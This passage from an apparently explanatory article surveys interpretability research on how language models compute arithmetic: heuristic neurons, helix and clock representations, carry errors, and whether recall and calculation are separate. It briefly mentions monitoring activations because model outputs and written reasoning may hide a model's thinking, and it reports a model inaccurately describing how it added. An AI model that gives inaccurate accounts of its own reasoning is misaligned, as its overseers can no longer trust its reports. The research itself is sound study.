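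Two leading teams have since given up this goal as their main focus. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on the safety of advanced AI. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate the causes of unwanted behaviour and a concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. One response is to monitor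 a model's activations directly, which may be possible without knowing the whole algorithm behind them.

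## What do feed-forward neurons do when a language model does arithmetic?

The small networks that learned to add on a clock were trained only on sums, whereas a language model learns arithmetic from whatever calculations occur in ordinary text. Two groups studied how language models do arithmetic and reached conflicting conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of neurons that each follow a simple numerical rule, with no single algorithm behind them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that language models add using the clock method.

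Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and each used a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. The open models that researchers have examined this way are small by current standards, with at most 70 billion weights, and they had to answer without written working or a calculator. The results therefore don't show how well current frontier models can calculate.

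### How the two numbers meet

In Llama3-8B, the calculation starts in the lowest feed-forward layer, which processes each number separately. About 1% of its neurons are enough for the task. One fires for numbers above 100, another for numbers near 17 or 170, and a third for numbers that end in 8. The model receives 68 as a single token, but this layer already makes the number's last digit available.

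A few attention heads then copy information about the numbers and the operator to the equals sign. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication takes 20. Three of them serve all four operations, one for each number and one for the operator. When Nikankin and colleagues stopped earlier heads from moving information to the positions these three copy from, performance didn't change. Each of the three therefore seems to carry information about a single token, and the two numbers first meet at the equals sign. (Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues had traced a similar route in 2023.)

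To find where the answer appears, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read it from the model's vectors at every position and layer. The classifiers succeeded only at the equals sign, from layer 16 of 32 upwards (counting from zero). For three of the four operations, the circuit has hardly any attention heads above that point, so the feed-forward layers must do most of the remaining computation. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction.

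Each of these layers has 14,336 neurons, but the model needs only a few of them for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time and ranked them by their average effect. Keeping the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5%, and replacing the others' activations with their averages preserved most of the circuit's performance. The important neurons vary by operation. On average, 54% of the neurons important for at least one of two operations were important for both.

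### Neurons as memories for number patterns

Nikankin and colleagues interpreted these neurons using the key-value account, which Geva and colleagues had developed for text and others had applied to facts. If the account extends to arithmetic, a neuron's key should match a numerical pattern, and its value vector should promote numbers that fit that pattern.

They plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24, for example, fires for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and its value vector promotes the tokens for those answers. For 226 - 68, it therefore raises the logit of 158 along with those of about 30 other numbers. Of the subtractions plotted, 4,216 have answers in this range, so the neuron can't be an entry for one memorised sum.

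Nikankin and colleagues call neurons like this direct heuristics, because they respond to both numbers and promote possible answers. Indirect heuristics respond to only one of the numbers, and their value vectors often supply information for later layers instead of promoting an answer. The researchers identified several kinds of pattern by eye:

- a number or answer lies within a range
- it leaves a particular remainder, for example 3 after division by 5
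- it has certain digits, for example a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units
- the two numbers are equal, in which case some subtraction neurons promote 0
- the answer to a division belongs to a small set, such as 4, 5 and 7

A program then matched neurons to patterns automatically. For the pattern "the first number is even", it counted the n prompts that fit and selected the n prompts on which the neuron was most active. If at least 60% of the selected prompts fit the pattern, the neuron counted as a match. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplied the activation by the logit that the value vector gives the right answer. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers) matched at least one pattern.

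The 60% threshold is stricter for some patterns than for others. A neuron unrelated to parity would still select even numbers about half the time, but one unrelated to the last digit would select numbers ending in 8 only a tenth of the time. A match can also leave up to 40% of the selected prompts unexplained. The 91% figure is good evidence that these neurons respond to numerical patterns, but weaker evidence that the named patterns fully describe them.

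### What happens without the heuristic neurons

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect accuracy on the sums they seem to help solve. They set all the neurons for one pattern to zero and compared accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern and prompts that didn't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that fit, and by less on the others.

So a pattern's neurons matter most where the pattern applies, but the model can usually answer without them. One reason is that some neurons don't fire for every prompt that fits their pattern. Another is that several patterns support each answer. In a second experiment, removing neurons from all the patterns that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from patterns that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the patterns that applied brought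 accuracy close to zero.

A made-up example shows how rules that fit many answers can still pick out one. Suppose three neurons fire for 226 - 68. The first promotes answers from 150 to 180 and the second promotes answers that end in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178 as the only numbers that fit both. The third promotes answers with a remainder of 58 after division by 100, and only 158 fits all three. The model doesn't have to rule anything out step by step, because contributions to the logits add up. If each neuron adds 1 to every answer that fits its rule, the totals are:

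| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 58 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 or 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 58 or 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right answer scores highest even though no neuron promotes only that answer, much as subject heads and relation heads can jointly favour "Italy" in factual recall. Such a system can fail if the first neuron doesn't fire, because 158 then ties with 58, 258 and every other number that ends in 58.

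The model's arithmetic errors seem to happen because neurons whose rules match the prompt contribute too little to the right answer, not because there are too few of them. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller, either because they fired weakly or because their value vectors gave that answer too little weight.

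The researchers concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising answers or running a robust algorithm. They also examined training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B, starting when it first became good at arithmetic, and found no sign that it had used a different method earlier. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and those already present in a snapshot accounted for 79% of the heuristic neurons' contribution on average. The small network, by contrast, memorised its training sums before switching to a general rule, though Pythia could also have had a memorising stage that ended before the first snapshot.

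### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how the model represents a number before it calculates anything. They took GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer for every number from 0 to 360 and found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with a period of 10 gives the same value for 8, 18 and 28, so it records the last digit. For numbers below 100, the vectors also had a part that grew steadily with the number. A point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix, like a coiled spring, so they modelled each number n as

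vector(n) ≈ C × (n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), …, cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100))

The nine terms in brackets are the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix fitted to the model's vectors. The period of 100 was included partly because it stood out in the data and partly because people count in tens.

A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the helix, so the paper tests this with activation patching. For example, if the clean sum is 17 + 25 and the altered sum is 60 + 25, the test replaces the vector for 60 with the vector that the formula gives for 17, then measures how much the logit of 42 rises. If the formula's nine terms contain what the model needs, its vector should raise that logit almost as much as the real vector for 17 does.

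They compared the helix with a polynomial and with principal components, the directions in which the model's vectors vary most. All three had nine terms. The table shows the rise in the right answer's logit at the best layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
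| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, and removing the helix from the model's vectors did about as much damage as removing the whole vectors. But principal components did better than the helix on the last three tasks, so the model must use something about numbers that the helix does not capture. This limits the comparison with Nikankin and colleagues, whose account also covers multiplication and division.

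### From helix to answer

GPT-J has 28 layers. Its attention heads, mostly those in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of a and b to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

The evidence for this division is how well the helix for a + b fits each layer's output and whether that output affects the logits directly or through later layers. The fit improves from layer 14 to 18, and these layers act mostly through later ones. From layer 19, the fit gets worse and more of the effect on the logits is direct. At the last position, the nine-term helix for a + b sometimes reproduced the effect of the residual stream better than 27 principal components.

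Kantamneni and Tegmark found about the same sparsity among neurons as Nikankin and colleagues. With 1% of GPT-J's neurons active and the rest fixed at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. They described the input to each of these neurons as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b, plus a linear part. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance. In the one-layer network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, a similar replacement of the activations barely hurt performance.

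The account also lacks direct evidence for its central step. The clock algorithm multiplies cosines and sines to get from the helices of a and b to the helix of their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw the helices before this step and the new helix after it, but couldn't isolate the multiplication. They accept that the model could be using the clock alongside other methods. The helix for a + b also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, and they suggest that its gated feed-forward layers may be the reason.

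### Rough size and last digit

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 in 2025. They used learned features rather than neurons. These features are the units of a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into a sum of about 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 that leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, and it needs no separate step for carrying.

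The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of a journal's 36th volume, and the first volume had appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The last digit changed from 5 to 8, as the proposed path requires.

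When they asked the model how it had found 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They attribute this to models learning to describe calculations by imitating the descriptions in their training text, and learning to calculate separately. Asking a model how it adds therefore won't show whether it uses heuristics or the clock algorithm.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about as small and as faithful as circuits of learned features.

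### Are heuristics and the clock the same neurons?

The two descriptions can be hard to tell apart for a single neuron. For example, a neuron's activation might follow a wave with a period of 10 that peaks at answers ending in 8. The program that Nikankin and colleagues used would take the 10% of prompts that activate the neuron most, find that all their answers end in 8, and label the neuron a heuristic for that digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the same neuron as part of the period-10 circle.

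Some range neurons could also follow waves. A neuron that follows a wave with a period of 100 and fires only near the top could be active for answers from 150 to 180, but it would then also be active from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. A neuron that fires in only one of these ranges can't be following such a wave, although it could help with the linear part of the helix. The model needs something like this linear part to distinguish 58 from 158, which are the same point on every circle because all four periods divide 100 exactly.

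Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suggest a similar overlap between heuristics and digits. In a small set of neurons from Llama 3 8B, one that fired for even answers belonged to a group for the units digit, and one that fired for answers from 900 to 999 belonged to a group for the hundreds digit. But the list of patterns that Nikankin and colleagues used also includes remainders after division by 3, 7 and 13, which don't correspond to any circle in the helix.

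The accounts differ more in how the neurons work together. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron contributes separately, and neurons with related patterns need not write in related directions. In the clock account, neurons with the same period should write to the same circle, their outputs should add up to a point at the angle of the answer, and later layers should use that angle. If researchers move the point to the angle of a different sum, the model should output that sum.

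In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in Llama-3.1-8B by giving it ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model answers this question by adding 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converting 14 to February, even though a circle of 12 months would be enough to find the answer.

Feed-forward layer 18 combines the two inputs. Just before this layer, swapping the starting month or the number of months between questions produced the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month had far less effect, but swapping the answer worked almost perfectly. The researchers then looked for neurons in the layer whose value vectors pointed largely into the part of the residual stream that held the sum, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer.

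Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group wrote to the circle with its own period. When the model was asked what time it is four hours after 18:00, each group's outputs added up to an arrow pointing towards 22 on its circle. The bag-of-heuristics account does not predict this arrangement.

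Moving the arrows generally changed the answer as the clock account predicts. For example, setting the sum for "four months after March" to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June. But these changes worked only when the researchers made the signal ten times its normal strength. The researchers suggest that these circles alone may not be enough to override what the later layers do.

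Swapping activations between tasks avoids this problem, because the model produced those activations itself. Copying the activations for the sum in "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt tended to make the model output 14, and sometimes 114. An output of 114 would make sense if the copied activations specify a position on the circles but not the hundreds. The model could also have the right sum when its final answer was wrong. When it answered a month question incorrectly, such as 20 months after October, copying its activations into an addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

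Two of the 28 neurons deal with parity. One is active when the answer is odd and the other when it is even, and they have opposite effects on the output. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Nikankin and colleagues would call them heuristics for odd and even answers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would call them the circle with a period of 2. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second explains how these neurons relate to the other 26.

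For addition in this model, heuristics and the clock look like two descriptions of largely the same neurons. The process fits the usual meaning of an algorithm, because it computes answers for many inputs through an intermediate quantity that other tasks can use. The model still makes mistakes, so the algorithm isn't robust. Feucht and colleagues didn't study multiplication or division, so their results don't replace the heuristic account of those operations.

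The evidence for the multiplication step is still partial. A neuron in a gated layer multiplies two matches, the kind of operation the clock needs. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one match for each input. In ordinary addition, both matches responded to both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that the model combines the numbers by the clock's formulas.

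A more decisive test would take all 3,200 heuristic neurons for one operation, split each neuron's value vector into the part that lies on the circles or the line of the helix and the part that doesn't, and remove one part at a time. If the clock account is complete, removing the second part should have little effect on accuracy. A clear drop would mean that the neurons also work in ways that the helix leaves out. The result could differ between operations, and both kinds of processing could occur together. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes the same point about comparing quantities, where heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

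### Changing one digit at a time

Baeumel and colleagues looked for separate groups of neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds. For the units, they chose neurons that respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both require 7 + 1, but differently to sums with other units digits. They did the same for the other places. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in each layer they examined belonged to one of these groups for addition, so the groups are far larger than the sets of 200 or 28.

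They then copied the activations of the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, and the model answered 573. Only the last digit changed, which is hard to explain unless this group controls the units digit. The units digit gives the same information as a position on the circle with a period of 10, so the result is also compatible with the clock.

However, the swap often failed. In Llama 3 8B, it produced the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rate fell as low as 7.5% for the tens in subtraction. These rates come from the selection threshold that worked best for each group, so a threshold chosen in advance might do worse. Results for OLMo 2 7B were similar to those for Llama 3 8B.

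None of these sums involved a carry. The researchers tested carries separately by copying the units group from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231. If the group followed the schoolbook method, 7 + 5 would put a 2 in the units and carry 1, changing the answer from 578 to 582. The model favoured 572 instead. The group had supplied the digit but not the carry, so some other part of the model must handle carrying. This is evidence that these neurons don't follow the schoolbook method, but they could still be part of a method that gets the carry from a separate estimate of the answer's size.

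### Symbols, words and code

A model can solve a problem in one format and fail the same problem in another. On one set of multiplications, Llama-3-8B answered 75% correctly when they were written in symbols, 97% in Python code and 65% as word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested whether models use different neurons for different formats, in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama 3.2 models.

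The researchers ranked the important neurons for each format separately. The three lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, which suggests that the formats share a core of neurons and that lower-ranked neurons are more specific to each format. For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all its performance when the researchers kept 100 to 500 of the shared neurons per layer and averaged out the others in the upper feed-forward layers. Performance fell quickly when they removed only the shared neurons.

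They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

The researchers concluded that failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. But the copied activations come from layers where the model is already producing the answer, so the patch may only deliver the right answer to a run that lacked it. In that case, the fault could lie earlier, for example in how the model extracts the numbers from a word problem. The test does show that the model represents answers in a common way across formats, which the upper layers can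 use.

The neurons' roles varied more across formats than their importance did. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same set of pattern labels in all three formats, although the sets overlapped well above chance. The figure was highest for addition, at 53.9%. Some of the disagreement could come from neurons close to the 60% threshold, because a small change in activation can move them across it.

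### What the mistakes reveal

Nikankin and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not apply to models that split numbers into single digits. Such a model writes an answer from left to right, so it must allow for a carry before it has written the digits that cause it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

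They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the estimate for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. A small error in this estimate wouldn't change the carry. But if the true value is 0.99 or 1.01, the same error can change the carry and make the digit wrong by one. Most of the model's wrong digits were off by one, and they clustered where the true value was close to a whole number. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) adds that some models seem to get each of these close carries wrong independently, with roughly the same probability.

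Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications. For Qwen3.5-2B, the carry model fitted the errors worse than a flat line. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one 92.7% of the time. Random wrong digits would match in 44.4% of cases, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity. This would make sense if Qwen3.5-2B represented the circle with a period of 2 more reliably than the exact digit, but Bolton and colleagues examined only its answers, not its neurons.

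The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, both of which got far fewer answers right. How a model splits numbers into tokens may also matter. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), it determines whether models trained from scratch on addition develop wave-like representations. When each number is a single token, a model can add in several ways, and the representation it develops depends partly on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training.

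## Do facts and calculations use different parts of the same model?

Studies of facts have pointed mainly to early and middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, while studies of arithmetic have pointed to later ones at the equals sign. These studies mostly used different models and measured different things, which could explain the contrast. A fair comparison has to use the same model and procedure for both facts and arithmetic.

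### One measurement for both

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, did this with GPT-J. They paired questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" with others that had different numbers. They then copied the output of one feed-forward layer at one position from one run into the other, and measured the effect on the answer with the same average of relative changes that Nikankin and colleagues later used. To summarise the effects at every layer and position, they calculated what we can call the late share:

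late share = (sum of log(effect + 1) over the upper half of the layers at the last token) / (the same sum over all layers and positions)

The logarithm keeps a few very large effects from dominating. An effect of 3, for example, counts only twice as much as an effect of 1.

The late share for arithmetic was 40.2%, and the largest effects at the last token were in layers 19 and 20. But a layer could have a large effect because it passes on the two numbers rather than because it holds the result. To check this, Stolfo and colleagues also paired questions that had different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late share fell to 4.4% for these pairs, so these layers mostly carry information about the result.

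| Task in GPT-J | Late share |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with digits | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic with digits, both answers the same | 4.4% |
| Arithmetic with number words | 27.8% |
| Reading a number from the prompt | 8.7% |
| Recalling a fact | 4.2% |

In the reading task, the prompt gives the amounts of two things that Paul has, and the model has to output one of those amounts. The answer is a number but needs no calculation, so the low share suggests that the late layers do more than output numbers. For facts, the paired prompts differed only in the subject, as in "Paris is the capital of". The strongest effects were in early layers at the subject, which agrees with the work on early-layer recall. Three other models gave similar results for arithmetic. Their late shares were 33.5% to 43.2%, and fell to between 5.8% and 7.5% when the answers were the same.

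The late share counts only feed-forward layers, so it misses the attention blocks that extract many facts at the end of the prompt. Because it is also relative, a low value could reflect either large early effects or small late ones. Arithmetic has an early site too, in the first feed-forward layer at the two numbers. Both tasks therefore begin with early feed-forward layers processing the words that matter, but arithmetic also depends heavily on late feed-forward layers.

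Stolfo and colleagues also ranked 4,096 units in layer 19 by their effect on each task and compared the top 400. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared 50% of these units. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* later found a common core of neurons across formats, which is consistent with this overlap. Arithmetic and reading a number shared 22% to 23%. Arithmetic and facts shared 9% to 10%, about the same as the 9.8% expected from two random rankings.

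This result is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. The units the paper calls neurons are the entries of the layer's output vector, and each entry combines contributions from all 16,384 neurons in the usual sense. Two tasks could use different neurons that write to the same entries, or share neurons whose effects on the two tasks show up in different entries. Layer 19 is also a poor place to look for facts. It had the largest effect of the late layers on every task, but the late layers together account for only 4.2% of the total effect for facts. If the effects on facts in layer 19 are mostly noise, ranking the entries by those effects is close to random, and the ranking would overlap with any other at about the chance rate.

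### Weights that few inputs use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, compared tasks by the kind of weights they need rather than by where those weights are. Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises as its weights move in a given direction. When a model has memorised a passage word for word, the curvature for that passage is very high in some directions, because a small change to the weights there stops the model from reproducing it exactly. These directions differ from one passage to the next, so their curvature is low when averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 10 for a single text out of 100 and zero for the others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 100. The first averages only 0.1, while the second averages 1. High average curvature therefore tends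 to mark directions that many texts use.

Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, they averaged two kinds of product over about 20 million tokens: aaᵀ, where a is the input to W, and ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss at its output. Let vⱼ be the eigenvectors of the first average, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and uᵢ those of the second, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Then μⱼ shows how strongly typical inputs use the direction vⱼ, and λᵢ shows how sensitive the loss is to changes along uᵢ. The matrix is a sum of pieces:

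W = sum over all i and j of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The curvature for each piece is approximately λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept pieces in descending order of curvature until they made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. For example, if the λs are 4 and 1 and the μs are 3 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total, so the edit would delete the other three pieces.

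This edit changes layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. It modifies the two matrices that hold each neuron's input vectors, so it affects when neurons fire but not their output vectors. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
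| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Advanced maths questions (MMLU-Pro) | 23.4% | 15.8% | 68% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Facts in 26 relations | 74.9% | 64.4% | 86% |
| The same trivia with a Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
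| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Logical deduction about three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% | 108% |

The two trivia rows are the most informative comparison for facts. With the article in the prompt, the model could still find most answers, so the edit mainly affected recall rather than the ability to understand the question. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original for the chief executives of companies, but hardly changed for some relations whose facts appear often in training text, such as countries and their largest cities.

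One word problem shows the damage to arithmetic clearly. It asks for the total number of sheep in three cities that have 20, 80 and 160. The model wrote out the same correct reasoning before and after the edit, but the edited model then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. The format of the tests can't explain the whole pattern, because accuracy on MMLU-Pro maths questions fell by about a third, while accuracy on computer science questions in the same format went from 26.1% to 26.3%.

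Merullo and colleagues conclude that recall and arithmetic both depend on specialised directions that few inputs use. Heuristic neurons would fit, since each responds to a narrow numerical pattern. But the researchers acknowledge that the deleted directions could instead belong to a precise structure such as the clock, which a small disturbance might disrupt. They chose the three layers to edit by testing which best suppressed memorised text, and all three are late in the model. The model might therefore do worse on facts because the edits damaged the stage that outputs an answer, while the early lookup still worked.

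These results are compatible with those from GPT-J. Stolfo and colleagues studied where in the model each task has its effects, while Merullo and colleagues tested whether a task needs weights that most inputs don't use. Facts and arithmetic could rely on entirely separate narrow directions, and an edit that deletes such directions in bulk would still damage both. Researchers could test whether the tasks share any of these directions by restoring the deleted ones that matter most for trivia and checking whether arithmetic also recovers.

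### Does the damage go both ways?

A standard test for separate mechanisms comes from research on brain injuries. If damage to one area impairs speech but not arithmetic, and damage to another does the reverse, researchers call this a double dissociation. Finding only one of these effects is weaker evidence, because the impaired task may be harder. For example, almost any damage to a network could impair long calculations before it impairs answers to easy questions.

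*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studies models that combine attention with other ways of passing information between positions. Removing almost any group of components reduced accuracy on the multi-step maths test GSM8K to 0%, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, mostly fell by less than 6%. This shows that multi-step maths is easily disrupted, but not that the removed components were specific to maths, because no ablation sharply reduced TruthfulQA scores while leaving GSM8K accuracy mostly unchanged.

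*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) also found a one-way effect, in small models with a separate memory module: damage impaired chaining facts but not recalling them. Deleting a quarter of the module's weights left recall of single facts at 99.7%, but accuracy on new questions that chain two facts fell from 80.7% to 52.4%. Missing facts can't explain this drop, because if each fact survives with a probability of 0.997, both survive with a probability of about 0.994, and accuracy should have stayed near 80%. Perhaps the damaged module still retrieved facts clearly enough to output them, but not clearly enough to use them in another lookup. In that case, chaining would depend on the same memory as recall but be more sensitive to damage.

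Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report that recall and reasoning can each be impaired with little effect on the other. They looked for components of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that behaved differently on recall and reasoning questions, then disabled each set. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%. Disabling the same number of random components lowered both by 2%.

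The pattern is right, but the evidence is weak. There were only 30 questions of each type, so a 15-percentage-point effect would amount to only four or five questions. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments use one. Fartale and colleagues say early layers serve recall and later ones serve reasoning, yet the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and those that favoured recall ran from 3 to 19, with some gaps, plus 25. The reasoning questions included puzzles about unfamiliar languages, which differ from questions about capitals in many ways besides requiring reasoning. None of the questions tested arithmetic.

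*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a double dissociation between language and physical reasoning in the larger model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In one example, the model was asked to explain what happens to a rubber band left in a hot car. Zeroing the top 5% of neurons for language produced grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while zeroing the top 5% for physical reasoning produced grammatical text with wrong conclusions. This example illustrates separate neurons for two abilities, but one question isn't enough to tell how reliable the effect is, and neither ability is recall or arithmetic.

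Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared arithmetic with language in five models. They found a circuit for each of ten tasks, then ran each task with only another task's circuit intact. They gave everything outside the circuit activations from an altered prompt with a different answer. The faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than the full model given the altered prompt. The table gives some of the scores for Qwen3-8B, using circuits made of the top 2.5% of connections. Naming a category means completing phrases such as "roses, and other" with "flowers". Of the ten tasks, this one is the closest to recalling a fact.

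| Circuit found for | Score on sums in symbols | Score on sums in words | Score on subject-verb agreement | Score on naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in symbols | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic circuits work for sums in either format and are almost useless for the language tasks. The separation is less clear in the other direction, since the circuit for naming categories scores 0.29 on sums in symbols, nearly half the arithmetic circuit's score. Such circuits probably include general-purpose connections that arithmetic also needs. Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic are largely separate, but they warn that low overlap between circuits does not necessarily mean they are independent, because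 a few shared connections can matter a great deal.

Their experiment also differs from a test for double dissociation. It keeps only one circuit and checks whether that circuit is enough for another task, without measuring what the full model loses when the circuit is removed. The arithmetic circuit could be insufficient for grammar and still contain connections that grammar requires.

Kisako and colleagues also found a circuit for identifying which part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 \* 5 in 6 + 2 \* 5. A person would need this step to solve the sums, but the circuit scored only 0.24 on them. The researchers suggest that models may compute several terms at once, perhaps with heuristics, instead of working through an expression in order.

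None of these experiments tests both fact recall and arithmetic after disabling the components for one, then again after disabling the components for the other. Researchers could already do this by silencing the heuristic neurons for addition and testing recall, then silencing neurons for a large set of facts and testing addition. To rule out differences in difficulty, they would have to choose recall and addition questions that the intact model answers about equally well.

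### Questions that need more than one step

Recall and calculation are easiest to separate when each question needs only one of them, but many questions need facts and a procedure for combining them. For example, the model that Feucht and colleagues studied had to recall that August is the eighth month before it could add six. Chaining two facts also requires a procedure, because the answer to the first lookup becomes the input to the second.

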